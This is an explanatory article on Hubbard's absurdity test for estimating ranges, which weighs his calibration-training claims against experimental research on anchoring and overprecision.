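# Hubbard's absurdity test: estimating a range by starting absurdly wide

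## How the absurdity test works

The absurdity test is a technique for estimating an unknown number as a range. The estimator starts with a range so wide that both ends are absurd, then moves each end inward until the values there are only unlikely. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who trains managers and analysts to put numbers on their uncertainty, teaches it in *How to Measure Anything* (second edition, 2010). It is one of five methods in the book for correcting overconfidence. Most people who say they are 90% sure of a range are right much less often than that.

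### The wingspan of a 747

One of Hubbard's quiz questions asked for the wingspan of a Boeing 747 in feet. A student answered 100 to 120, then said she had no idea whether this was right. Hubbard replied that twenty feet is a very narrow range for somebody with no idea, and began asking her about other wingspans. She said that 20 feet was impossible and that less than 50 was not very likely, so she took 50 as her lower bound. She ruled out 500 feet after a pause. When Hubbard tried 300 feet, the length of a football field, she settled on 250 as her upper bound, and agreed that she was 90% certain the wingspan was between 50 and 250 feet.

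According to Boeing, the early 747-100 and 747-200 have a wingspan of 195 feet 8 inches, and the later 747-400 has a wingspan of 212 feet. Boeing's *design highlights* list 224 feet 5 inches for the 747-8, the largest model. The student's second range includes all of these figures, while her first range misses the smallest by 75 feet.

A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Hubbard calls it a 90% confidence interval, though he knows that many statisticians object to this use of the term. These statisticians, called frequentists, hold that a wingspan is a fixed value that is either in the range or not, and that probability applies only to repeatable random events. Hubbard uses probability to describe what a person knows, so his 90% interval describes the estimator's knowledge as much as it describes the aeroplane.

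A single answer can't show whether someone is good at estimating ranges, because even a good estimator's 90% intervals should miss about one time in ten. The better measure is the hit rate, the share of a person's ranges that contain the true value. A person is calibrated if their hit rate matches their stated confidence, so that their 90% intervals are right about 90% of the time. Even a ten-question quiz can expose a bad mismatch. Hubbard calculates that a calibrated person would capture five or fewer of the ten true answers in only one of every 612 quizzes.

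People usually give ranges that are too narrow for the confidence they state, an error called overprecision (Hubbard calls it overconfidence). The student's first range is a fair example, more because she abandoned it as soon as somebody asked about values outside it than because it missed the true value.

Hubbard puts much of the blame on anchoring, in which a number already in mind pulls later estimates toward it. Some estimators tell him that they make a range by thinking of a single number, then adding and subtracting an "error". The bounds then stay too close to that number. This explanation is plausible, but the psychologists Block and Harper point out that the best-known demonstration of anchoring does not directly test it. In that demonstration, a number supplied by the experimenter shifted people's single estimates.

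### From $1,000 to $10 billion

Hubbard's remedy is to start with an absurdly wide range and narrow it. Suppose a company wants to build a plastic injection moulding factory and the estimator has no idea what it will cost. The estimator starts with a range of $1,000 to $10 billion, then looks for a reason to move either bound. The new equipment alone will cost $12 million, so the lower bound rises to that figure. A cost of $1 billion would exceed that of all the company's other factories combined, so the upper bound falls to $1 billion. These two facts reduce the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound from ten million to about 83.

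The range has to be narrowed further from there. A factory cannot cost less than the equipment inside it, so there is practically no chance of a figure below $12 million. A 90% interval with equal tails should leave a 5% chance below its lower bound, so $12 million is a useful minimum, but the lower bound should be higher.

At each step, the estimator replaces the question "What do I think this value could be?" with "What values do I know to be ridiculous?", as Hubbard words them. People who refuse to answer the first question can usually answer the second. Hubbard uses the technique whenever an expert says that there is no way to know, or gives a range and calls it a guess. He reports that experts always know some values to be absurd, however little they think they know. The instructions to his first quiz include a hint based on the same idea, which is that the reader may not know when Newton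 published the law of gravitation, but knows that Newton did not live in ancient Greece or in the twentieth century.

Starting absurdly wide is also meant to reverse the effect of anchoring. If people adjust too little from their starting point, bounds that start at a best guess end up too close together, while bounds that start far outside it end up too far apart. The test would therefore not remove anchoring, but it would help someone whose ranges are usually too narrow. The 747 dialogue doesn't clearly illustrate this effect, because the student had already named 100 and 120 feet before Hubbard suggested any absurd values.

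Hubbard tells estimators to discard obviously absurd answers and stop when they reach ones that are "still unlikely but not entirely implausible". He calls this the edge of their knowledge about the quantity.

### The other four methods

Hubbard lists the absurdity test last of five methods, under the heading "Reverse the anchoring effect". The others are:

- Repetition and feedback. The estimator takes several quizzes in a row and sees the true answers after each.
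- The equivalent bet, a comparison between betting on the range and betting on a wheel with known odds.
- Pros and cons. The estimator thinks of two reasons to trust the estimate and two reasons why it could be wrong. In the third edition (2014) Hubbard drops the pros and asks only for reasons to doubt. The instructions for the absurdity test keep their wording.
- The separate-bounds question, which Hubbard lists as "Avoid anchoring". It treats each end of the range as a yes-or-no question of its own.

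In the calibration chapter, Hubbard cites published research to support feedback, pretend betting, and considering pros and cons. He supports the separate-bounds question and the absurdity test with the anchoring argument and his own experience as a trainer. He calls the equivalent bet one of the most important of the five techniques but doesn't say the same of the absurdity test, which is meant to produce a first range for the estimator to check.

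In the equivalent bet, an estimator who has given a range meant to be a 90% interval for the year Newton published can win $1,000 in one of two ways. They can bet on the range, which pays if the true year lies inside it, or spin a dial that has a 90% chance of winning. According to Hubbard, about 80% of people prefer the dial. They must think the dial is more likely to win, so their range is not a true 90% interval. It may be a 50% or 65% interval, and they should widen it. Someone who prefers to bet on the range believes it has more than a 90% chance of containing the year, and should narrow it. The range is a true 90% interval only if the estimator has no preference between the two. The bet can be imaginary, since Hubbard reports that real bets improve people's assessments only slightly more.

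The separate-bounds question tests each end of the range on its own. A 90% interval leaves a 10% chance of a miss, which Hubbard splits equally, 5% above the upper bound and 5% below the lower. The estimator should therefore be 95% sure that the true value is below the upper bound and 95% sure that it is above the lower. An estimator who is less sure of either bound moves it outward. Hubbard argues that asking about each bound separately keeps it from being anchored to a central guess.

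The two checks catch different mistakes. Suppose a range for the factory starts at the $12 million floor, and the cost has a 10% chance of exceeding its upper bound. The range has a 90% chance of containing the cost, so the estimator is indifferent between betting on it and spinning the dial, and the equivalent bet reveals no problem. The separate-bounds question does reveal one, because the estimator is only 90% sure that the cost will stay under the upper bound.

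### An expert who had no way of knowing

Hubbard's other worked dialogue comes from a computer security project at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. He asked a security expert for a 90% interval for the average time systems stay down after a computer virus strikes. The expert said they had no way of knowing. Some outages were short and some long, and nobody recorded them in detail because the priority was to get the system running again.

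Hubbard asked about the longest outage instead. The expert said the systems had never been down for two entire workdays, though probably for more than one. This put a ceiling on the average, which cannot exceed the longest outage. When Hubbard reminded him that the question was about the average, the expert called anything over 10 hours highly unlikely. Some outages lasted only a couple of hours, so Hubbard asked whether the average could be that low. The expert thought it was at least 6. Hubbard read the range back as 6 to 10 hours. The expert, who had taken the calibration quizzes, thought about it and said that a range with a 90% chance of being right would be more like 4 to 12.

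The expert judged his own first range too narrow, even though the technique starts with an absurdly wide one. When setting the lower bound, he rejected 2 hours and then jumped to 6 without considering 3, 4 or 5, which were unlikely but not absurd. He had also gone back to estimating the average, which he thought was "at least 6", and nobody had asked him whether 5 hours would be absurd.

If his belief was bell-shaped (a normal distribution) and 4 to 12 hours was his true 90% interval, the curve centres on 8 hours with a standard deviation of 2.43 hours. The range of 6 to 10 hours then has only a 59% chance of containing the average. The chance of an average above 10 hours, which he had called highly unlikely, is about 21%.

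### Where "no longer absurd" leaves the bounds

An estimator who follows the stopping rule exactly will tend to make the opposite error and set the range too wide, because a value stops being absurd well before there is a 5% chance of something more extreme. If the estimator's belief follows a normal distribution, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, 1% lies more than 2.326 above it, and 0.1% lies more than 3.090 above it. Dividing 2.326 and 3.090 by 1.645 shows how many times wider the interval is if the estimator stops at 1% or 0.1% instead of 5%. The last column applies this to the Veterans Affairs expert.

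| Chance left beyond each bound | Resulting interval | Width relative to the 90% interval | Average downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1 | 4 to 12 hours |
| 1% | 98% | 1.41 | 2.3 to 13.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 1.88 | 0.5 to 15.5 hours |

For costs that could span several orders of magnitude, the bell shape fits better on a logarithmic scale, where the excess width multiplies the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom. If someone's true 90% interval for a factory were $40 million to $400 million, stopping at the 1% points would give roughly $25 million to $640 million, making the top 26 times the bottom instead of 10 times.

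The row of the table that applies to an estimator depends on what they mean by "absurd", and Hubbard's usage does not settle the meaning. In the Veterans Affairs case, he describes averages of 1 hour and 24 hours as equally absurd, but on the curve above, the chance of an average below 1 hour is about 0.2%, while the chance of one above 24 hours is effectively zero. He also tells the estimator to discard values that are "ridiculous" in one place, "extremely unlikely" in another, and "highly unlikely" in the summary list. The last wording would move the bounds further inward. Judging values one at a time, such as asking whether a wingspan of 250 feet would be absurd, is also a problem because a bound depends on the combined chance of all the values beyond it.

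Hubbard uses an equivalent bet as a final test of the resulting range. The estimator chooses between betting that the true value falls within the range and spinning a dial that gives a 90% chance of winning. If an expert stops at the 1% points, with a range of 2.3 to 13.7 hours, the bet on the range has a 98% chance of winning. He should prefer that bet, which means he should narrow the range until he has no preference between the two. If his range is 6 to 10 hours, the bet on it has a 59% chance of winning, so he should prefer the dial and widen the range.

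Experts will find it harder to notice that a range is too wide than that it is too narrow, because a range that is too wide can beat the dial by at most ten percentage points, while one that is too narrow can lose to it by far more. An adjustment that Hubbard uses for true-or-false questions would help here. The expert changes the size of the winning slice until the two bets seem equal, then reads his real confidence off the dial. If he is indifferent only when the dial wins 98% of the time, his range is a 98% interval.

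The separate-bounds question needs careful wording. Hubbard asks "Are you 95% certain" that the value is below the upper bound, and tells estimators what to do if they are less certain than that. But someone who has stopped at the 1% point is 99% certain, so they can truthfully answer yes and leave the bound where it is. Hubbard's wording therefore identifies ranges that are too narrow but misses those that are too wide, which the absurdity test is most likely to produce. The Uncertainty Project's *Estimator Calibration*, a guide to Hubbard's exercise, words the upper-bound question better by asking for the figure that the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The expert at 13.7 hours would then have to come down to 12, and the equivalent question for the lower bound would raise it from 2.3 hours to 4.

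Both checks compare the range with what the estimator believes. They can turn a 98% interval into a 90% one, but if that belief is mistaken, the corrected range will be too. Of Hubbard's five methods, only repetition and feedback compares the ranges with the true answers.

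## Experiments on anchoring and the order of setting bounds

Hubbard's anchoring argument depends on three claims: people build a range outward from a best guess, they stop too close to it, and they would also stop too soon if they moved inward from absurd values. Experiments give some support to the claim that people start from a best guess, but little to the claim that this is why their ranges are narrow. The third claim agrees with some research on anchoring, though most of that research concerns single estimates, not ranges.

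### Writing down a best guess

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1974 that anchoring at least partly causes overprecision. Block and Harper tested this in five of their six experiments. They reasoned that if people already start from a best guess in their heads, asking them to write it down should either make no difference or make them slightly more overconfident, because the guess would be more prominent.

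Writing down a best guess before giving a range made people less overconfident in Block and Harper's fifth experiment, in which 120 people gave 90% intervals for ten unfamiliar quantities. Those who simply gave a range had a hit rate of 34.5%, while those who first wrote down a best guess had a hit rate of 43.8%. A third group, told to keep a best guess in mind without writing it down, had a hit rate of 35.0%, about the same as those who simply gave a range. The typical upper bound was 5.6 times the lower bound among people who wrote down a guess, and less than 4 times among everyone else.

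Telling people to think of a best guess changed nothing. That would happen if people start with a best guess whether or not anyone asks for one, but also if silent guesses had no effect at all. These hit rates are harder to reconcile with the claim that the guess makes ranges too narrow. A defender of that claim could say that everyone was anchored, and that writing the guess down helped in some other way.

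Block and Harper's sixth experiment suggests that writing down a guess shows people how little they know. Some people rated, on a ten-point scale, their ability to estimate each quantity. The average rating was 4.3 among people who had made no guess and 3.5 among people who had just written one down. The absurdity test loses this benefit because it doesn't ask for a best guess.

Block and Harper also showed some people another participant's best guess. Seeing it pulled their answers towards that guess, as anchoring research would predict. In the sixth experiment, the centre of a person's range had an average correlation of 0.53 with the number they had seen. But across the experiments, these people's ranges were not significantly narrower than those of people who saw no number, and their hit rates were not significantly lower.

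### Asking about each bound separately

Hubbard's separate-bounds question is meant to reduce the influence of a central guess. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) summarises experiments from 2004 in which Soll and Klayman tested a similar question. People were less overconfident when they gave two separate bounds, each with 90% confidence, than when they gave an 80% interval in one go.

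Soll and Klayman found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On a bell curve, an 80% interval that narrow would have a hit rate of 39%. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern cite a comparison in which 80% intervals had a hit rate of 39% when people gave the whole range at once and 57% when they gave the bounds separately. On the same curve, a 57% hit rate corresponds to about 62% of the necessary width.

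The improvement may have a cause other than anchoring. Soll and Klayman think that asking two questions makes people search their memory twice, which brings up more varied evidence. In one experiment they also asked for a best estimate before, between or after the bounds, and the order did not affect the hit rate. If the best estimate were acting as an anchor, it should have lowered the hit rate most when it came first.

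Asking for each bound separately doesn't always raise the hit rate. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked 103 people to predict the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Their 90% intervals averaged 24°F in width. When the same people gave each bound separately, with 95% confidence in each, the average width was 33°F, partly because of eight very wide answers. Both kinds of range contained the actual temperature 73.8% of the time.

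### A preference for informative answers

Dorst and Mandelkern think people give narrow ranges because they are trying to be useful. A range of 1 million to 1 billion for the population of the United Kingdom is certain to be right, but it gives the listener almost no information. In ordinary conversation, people give up some accuracy to be more informative. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people do the same when a researcher asks for a 90% interval, a term few have seen before.

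This would explain why the stated confidence level has so little effect. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study in which 99% intervals were not significantly wider than 75% intervals. In Block and Harper's figures, people who made no best guess had a hit rate of about 35% for unfamiliar quantities, both in the experiments that asked for 50% intervals and in those that asked for 90% intervals.

It would also explain why people don't believe their own ranges. In another study that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many contained the true value. The average estimate was six, but someone who sincerely meant the ranges as 90% intervals should have said nine.

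Asking for each bound in a separate question affects the answers because it removes a reason to narrow the range. Suppose the possible answers for the UK population are ten bands of 10 million people each. A range of 60 to 80 million rules out eight bands, while a range of 50 to 100 million rules out only five, so the narrower range is more informative. But if the question is which number the population is 95% certain to exceed, "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million". Each is a complete answer, so the person has no reason to raise the number to narrow the range.

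Dorst and Mandelkern take this trade-off from a 1995 paper by Yaniv and Foster but measure informativeness differently. They also simulated people whose beliefs were perfectly calibrated and who answered with informative guesses. Even a modest preference for informativeness made the simulated ranges too narrow.

The theory doesn't explain why writing down a best guess helped in Block and Harper's experiments, or why separately chosen bounds still had a hit rate of only 57% when the target was 80%. It is also hard to test with cash incentives. Paying people whenever their range contains the right answer encourages them to give enormous ranges. Paying them for an overall hit rate of 90% encourages them to give nine ranges too wide to miss and one that is deliberately wrong.

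Still, if Dorst and Mandelkern are right, the absurdity test could work for a reason that Hubbard doesn't give. Estimators have no reason to be precise when judging whether a wingspan of 500 feet is ridiculous. The difficulty would return when they decide where to stop narrowing the range, because they may again want it to sound useful.

In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman offer another explanation that doesn't rely on anchoring. They propose that people judge the spread of possible values from a small sample in memory, which will often miss the extremes.

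### Moving inward from an absurd value

The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich have studied how people adjust from a starting value they know is wrong. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president might start from 1776, which they know is too early, and move forward. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich report that people described adjusting only when they had come up with the starting value themselves. In 2006 they reported that people tend to stop at the first plausible value they reach, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. Simmons and colleagues (2010) explain that many values usually seem plausible, so the first one people reach tends to be close to the starting point.

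An estimator who behaves this way and starts from an absurdly low bound will stop at the lowest value that seems plausible, which is very nearly what Hubbard tells estimators to do. It shouldn't matter how absurd the starting value is, because the lowest plausible value stays the same. The same theory offers much less support for the claim that people move too little from a best guess, because a best guess is already plausible and someone looking for a plausible value would have no reason to leave it.

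When people run the test, it may matter whether they think of the starting value themselves or get it from someone else. In the 747 dialogue, Hubbard suggested 500 feet and then 300. To get the adjustment that Epley and Gilovich describe, the student would have had to think of the absurd values herself.

Absurd numbers from other people affect estimates, though not necessarily through adjustment. *What have I just done?* recounts that people give a larger figure for the length of the Mississippi River if someone first asks them whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles than if the question uses 70 miles. But an absurdly high number doesn't always make the answer too high. In another experiment, people first considered whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 140, and then guessed on average that he had lived to about 67, when he had lived to 78.

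Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, argue that people adjust too little for a different reason, because they avoid changes that feel extreme. In one experiment, people saw an expert's prediction of the total points in a basketball game and then made their own. The last digit of each person's phone number determined how far their prediction could be from the expert's. When the limit was 6 points, people moved the full 6 points 44% of the time. When the limit was 15, they moved at least 6 points 57% of the time. If people stopped at the first plausible value, the limit would not make this difference.

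If this carries over to ranges, the size of the absurd starting range matters. The lower bound can rise only as far as the upper bound, so a wider starting range leaves more room and makes any given step feel smaller. People who start with a range of $1,000 to $10 billion might move their bounds further in than people who start with $1 million to $2 billion, and could even end up with narrower ranges.

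The best evidence that a change of starting point can reverse overprecision comes from Tversky and Kahneman. They asked one group for bounds that should have formed 80% intervals, but by Block and Harper's calculation, the intervals contained the true value only 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman then showed typical bounds from this group to a second group and asked for the odds that each bound was above the true value. The second group's answers stayed too close to even odds. Block and Harper calculate that the 32% intervals implied by these answers would have contained the true value 48% of the time, so they were too wide. However, the second group's starting point was a probability of 50%, and neither group began with an absurd value.

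More recent work casts doubt on the idea that people adjust away from an anchor but stop too early. If adjustment takes time, hurrying people should leave their answers closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), found no such effect in four studies with 898 people. They recommend discarding the current version of the theory, but still consider theories of adjustment the most promising explanation of anchoring. Their result weakens Hubbard's explanation for the absurdity test more than it weakens the test, which could widen ranges for other reasons.

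### Bounds before best guesses

The advice to ask for extreme values first is older than Hubbard's book. Hemming and colleagues, who work on expert judgement in conservation, cite Morgan and Henrion's 1990 textbook on uncertainty for the view that this order makes people think about extremes and "avoids anchoring on best estimates". Several formal methods for questioning experts use this order. In the four-step method, an expert gives the lowest realistic value, then the highest, then a best estimate, and then the probability that the true value lies between the two bounds.

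Mandel and colleagues ran three online experiments, with a combined final sample of 550 Canadian and American adults, to test whether it matters if people give a best estimate before or after the bounds. They randomly assigned people to one order or the other. Each person answered 18 questions with percentages. Some were general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Others were about the participants themselves, such as what percentage had petted a cat in the last three days, so that nobody could look up the answer.

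People chose their own confidence levels, which averaged between 71% and 77%. To compare the ranges fairly, Mandel and colleagues rescaled each one to 80% confidence. Suppose someone's best estimate was 40%, with bounds of 30% and 60% and a confidence of 70%. Multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each bound by 80/70 gives a range of about 29% to 63%.

| Experiment | People | Average width before rescaling, best estimate first | Average width before rescaling, bounds first | Hit rate of 80% intervals, best estimate first | Hit rate of 80% intervals, bounds first |
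|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 179 | 42.0 points | 42.7 points | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| 1b | 217 | 43.6 points | 41.4 points | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 154 | 38.6 points | 41.9 points | 60.5% | 64.3% |

None of the differences in width or hit rate was statistically significant. If people anchor on a best estimate, their ranges should have been narrower when they gave that estimate first. Mandel and colleagues found neither this nor the benefit that Block and Harper had reported from writing the best estimate down. The ranges were too narrow in both orders.

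They also tested whether thinking about the bounds first improved the best estimate itself. They ran nine tests, one for each of three types of question in each experiment, and eight showed no significant effect. But pooling the three experiments showed a small improvement of 0.285 standard deviations. This may be a slight reason to set the bounds first, though it concerns the best estimate rather than the range.

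These results count against Hubbard's diagnosis more than against his remedy. Mandel and colleagues asked directly for the lowest and highest "plausible" values. They didn't give people an absurd range to shrink or have them reject a series of ridiculous values before settling on a bound. People who gave the bounds first could also have silently formed a best guess beforehand. The on-screen sliders started at the bottom of the scale for every question, so people had to drag the upper bound up from zero, whereas the absurdity test would have had them bring it down from a value that was too high.

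The participants also differed from Hubbard's clients in that they were not experts and their pay did not depend on their answers. Percentages have a natural minimum and maximum, whereas the cost of a factory has no obvious maximum. An absurd starting range might help more with a quantity that has no natural limits.

### Spreading probability over every possible value

Haran and colleagues developed a method that, like the absurdity test, makes people consider extreme values before they have a range. It divides all possible values into intervals, and people assign a probability to each one so that the total is 100%. Haran and colleagues then calculate a 90% interval from these probabilities.

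In the Pittsburgh experiment, this method had a hit rate of 88.3%, compared with 73.8% for 90% intervals that people gave directly. In a second experiment, on temperatures in Washington, it raised the hit rate from 29.2% to 73.9%. In a third, people estimated when twentieth-century US presidents were first elected, and the hit rate rose from 54.3% to 76.9%.

The Washington experiment also bears on whether absurd values help. One version of the task covered temperatures from −15°F to 84°F, the record low and high in Washington for the month in question. Another added 50 degrees at each end, to cover −65°F to 134°F. Both versions used 10-degree intervals. People's ranges had an average width of 33.4°F in the first version and 33.5°F in the second. The hit rates were 81% and 69%, not a significant difference. Showing people absurd temperatures as well as extreme ones made no detectable difference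 to the width of their ranges, although the groups averaged only 23 people.

Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that the method makes people less confident. People who see a row of intervals may feel they ought to put some probability in most of them, even those they consider impossible, which would widen the calculated range without changing what they believe. Hu and Simmons therefore asked people for a best guess, had some of them spread probability over all the outcomes, and then measured everyone's confidence in the guess in the same way. In ten experiments, spreading the probability usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect.

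Someone who only needs a range may not mind this, since a wider range that contains the true value is useful however the estimator feels about it. But if the extra width comes from the layout of the task, it will also appear in ranges that were already wide enough, and the absurdity test carries a similar risk.

Haran and colleagues also found that after people had used the new method, they gave wider ranges with the ordinary one, averaging 20.8 years for the presidents instead of 15.6. That would make the new method useful as training, but Hu and Simmons tried to repeat the result and could not.

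In 2004, Winman, Hansson and Juslin tested a procedure that comes closer to shrinking a range. As Haran and colleagues describe it, people saw a range and stated the probability that it contained the true value. They then saw a narrower range if that probability was above the target, or a wider one if it was below, until the stated probability matched the target. The final ranges were less overprecise than ranges people produced directly, but people went back to narrow ranges as soon as they had to produce their own. The procedure resembles Hubbard's equivalent bet more than the absurdity test, because it began with a range around a particular value and could move in either direction.

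None of these experiments isolates the effect of starting with an absurdly wide range. To do that, researchers would have to ask two groups for 90% intervals on the same quantities, give only one group an absurd range to shrink, and compare how often each group's intervals contain the true values.

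## What before-and-after records of training show

Hubbard teaches the absurdity test in a half-day course with his four other methods, and he records how trainees do on a series of tests. These records can't isolate the effect of the absurdity test, but they suggest that people who learn all five methods give much better ranges. It is less clear how many become calibrated, and whether they learn to judge their own knowledge or only become less confident.

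### Hubbard's own trainees

By 2009 Hubbard had results for more than 200 people. They took a test of ten ranges, then up to four more of 20 ranges each, and saw the answers after every test. On the first test, 56% of people got five or fewer ranges right, which a calibrated person would almost never do. By the end of the fifth test, Hubbard counted 75% of the trainees as calibrated. Another 10% had improved significantly without becoming calibrated, and 15% showed no significant improvement. Hubbard doesn't think the last group matters much, because he never needed their estimates for a real project.

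Hubbard's later figures are slightly better. *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014), an article he co-wrote for Analytics, reports that about 80% of trainees become nearly perfectly calibrated, based on data from more than 900 people. By the time of his Warsaw conference talk, *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It* (2024), he had trained over 2,000 people. Their 90% intervals contained the true value 55% of the time before training and 86% after.

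The average hit rate is useful because it doesn't depend on where Hubbard sets the pass mark, but it can't show how many people are calibrated. An average of 86% could mean that 80% of trainees have a hit rate of 90% and the rest have 70%, or that everyone has 86%.

### Passing by luck

A 20-question test is too short to distinguish a calibrated person from a moderately overconfident one. Hubbard acknowledged this in a 2024 podcast episode with Spencer Greenberg, *Measuring everything that matters*. He said about 80% of trainees count as calibrated because, with so few questions, he can't tell them apart from a perfectly calibrated person.

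He also excused people from later tests if they showed good calibration early, and found that this motivated them. Trainees who did badly therefore got another try, while those who did well, perhaps by luck, didn't have to take another test.

The table gives the chance of passing for people whose true hit rate stays the same throughout, assuming a pass requires 17 correct ranges out of 20 (Hubbard's exact rule may differ).

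| True hit rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 36% |
| 80% | 41% | 88% |
| 90% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Someone with a true hit rate of 80% misses twice as often as they should but would very probably pass eventually. Hardly any of the trainees would have passed if they had stayed at 55%, though, so most must have improved a great deal. The scoring doesn't show whether they improved to 90% or only to about 80%.

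The first test is even less reliable because it has only ten questions. Hubbard (2014), in *How to Measure Anything Workbook*, writes that people appear calibrated on ten-question tests about as often as you would expect if they were uncalibrated and some got lucky. Anyone he excused based on that test alone may well have been uncalibrated but lucky.

Excusing people could exaggerate the share of trainees who became calibrated, but it could also understate how much the average trainee improved. The average hit rate in Hubbard's 2009 data rises over the first two or three tests and then levels off short of 90%, which he blames on a few poor performers. If the best scorers had already left, the later averages would mostly cover people who were still struggling.

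### Predictions at Giga

Hubbard's best evidence that calibration training carries over from trivia to real events comes from 1997. He trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, an IT research firm, then asked them to mark 20 predictions about the industry true or false and state their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. One prediction was that Intel would release its 300 MHz Pentium chip by June 1. Sixteen of Giga's clients, all chief information officers without the training, judged the same predictions.

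The clients were badly overconfident. They gave 58 answers with 90% confidence and got fewer than 60% of these right. Of the 21 answers they called certain, 67% were right. The analysts' confidence was close to their actual success rate, though they were slightly overconfident at the top of the scale. At the bottom, where they claimed 50% confidence, they were right about 65% of the time. They didn't get more predictions right than the clients did, but they were more careful about when they claimed to be confident.

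This is evidence for calibration training, but not directly for its effect on ranges. Every question had two possible answers, so participants had no bounds to set and could not use the absurdity test. Hubbard also didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and analysts may differ from chief information officers in other ways. He attributes the difference entirely to the training, noting that the analysts had been just as overconfident on trivia beforehand. That makes his explanation more plausible, but trivia and industry predictions are different tasks.

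### Weaker results elsewhere

Dale Roenigk of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill gave Hubbard's training to his students. They improved significantly, but far fewer of them became calibrated than in Hubbard's own workshops. Hubbard suggests this was because students are rarely asked for estimates and had no real motivation to do well. In his workshops, the people who improved least were nearly always those who didn't expect anyone to use their estimates.

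Hubbard has another explanation for the poor results that some readers and clients got from their own workshops. In every case, he found that they had left out some of his methods, in particular the equivalent bet. He gives no figures for these workshops. If he is right, the equivalent bet contributes a lot to the training, but we can infer little from this about the absurdity test.

Goldenson and Stoddard (2013) also had some success with similar advice. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, they describe training software engineering students and professionals to give 90% intervals. They borrowed some of Hubbard's trivia questions, and their first test asked for the wingspan of a 747. They told people to avoid anchoring on an initial answer and to think about why they might be wrong before reducing their uncertainty.

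Goldenson and Stoddard report that people became better at recognising how uncertain they were. People also answered questions about software projects more accurately and with less uncertainty when they received more background and figures for comparable projects. Better judgment should have these effects, but here the extra information may have contributed more than the training.

### Seventy intelligence analysts

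The most informative test of Hubbard's training is an independent study by Kelly and Mandel (2024), *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, which tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after his online course. Neither researcher had ties to Hubbard's company, and the Canadian government paid the normal price for the course. One of the intelligence organisations that used the course had requested the study. Mandel also led the experiments on whether people should give a best estimate before or after their bounds.

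The course takes three to four hours and includes six tests with feedback. It teaches people to use the equivalent bet, and to assume that their answer is wrong and explain why. According to the course, most people who use the bet discover that their range is too narrow, but then widen it too little. The course therefore teaches people to start with an extremely wide range and use the bet to narrow it.

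This is the absurdity test with a better stopping rule. Estimators keep narrowing the range after its values stop being absurd, until they have no preference between the two bets. Hubbard told Greenberg that people seem to become better calibrated when they start wide, for a reason "we haven't quite figured out". He thought anchoring might be involved.

Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts about eight days before the course and again about two days after it. Each test had 20 true-or-false questions and 20 range questions, all about the populations of large cities. An analyst might have to say whether New York was larger than Tokyo, or give a 90% interval for Toronto's population. Kelly and Mandel used different questions in the two tests, but matched them for difficulty or familiarity using results from an earlier group.

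For ranges, miscalibration was the gap between an analyst's hit rate and 90%, in either direction. It fell sharply after the course, with an effect size (*d*) of 1.05, which means the average improvement was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts started out underconfident and became more so (*d* = 0.37).

Kelly and Mandel don't report the hit rates for ranges before and after training, but their other figures allow an estimate. Across both tests, the average hit rate was 56%, which is 34 percentage points below the 90% target. Their averages and test statistics imply that it rose by about 36 points from the first test to the second, from about 38% to about 74%. A similar calculation gives the analysts' average confidence on the true-or-false questions.

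| Measure | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of 90% intervals | about 38% | about 74% |
| True-or-false answers that were correct | 80% | 76% |
| Average confidence in those answers | about 70% | about 62% |

The analysts' gain on ranges was about as large as the one in Hubbard's own records, but they started lower and were still well short of 90% afterwards. They took the full course, including the equivalent bet, so missing methods can't explain the shortfall. Hubbard's scoring could explain part of the difference between their results and his success rate. Someone with a true hit rate of 74% would have a 58% chance of getting 17 or more ranges right in at least one of four tests.

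### Better judgment or less confidence

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident without making them better at judging what they knew. Better judgment should have made them less confident where they had been overconfident and more confident where they had been underconfident, but they became less confident in both cases.

Most training data can't show this difference, because most people start out overconfident on both kinds of question. Hubbard reports that before training, people expect to get 74% of his true-or-false questions right but actually get 62%. If such people become less confident about everything, their calibration improves on both. The Giga result has the same weakness, since the untrained clients were overconfident too. Kelly and Mandel call it fortuitous that their two tasks produced opposite errors, and note that the course would have looked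 highly effective if they had tested only ranges.

The size of the gain on ranges doesn't show whether analysts learned to tell which of their ranges were the least reliable. If errors follow a bell curve, an analyst could raise their hit rate from 38% to 74% just by making every range about 2.3 times as wide.

After the second test, the analysts rated how familiar they were with each city. Their ranges were slightly narrower for cities they knew better, which is reasonable, but also slightly less likely to contain the true population (the average correlation between familiarity and a correct range was −0.14). They still seem to have overestimated how much their familiarity with a city told them about its population.

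Kelly and Mandel also point out that analysts who improved more on ranges didn't tend to improve more on true-or-false questions. The correlation between the two changes in miscalibration was −0.06 and not significant. They take this as further evidence against the idea that the gains came from better self-knowledge, a general skill that should help with both tasks.

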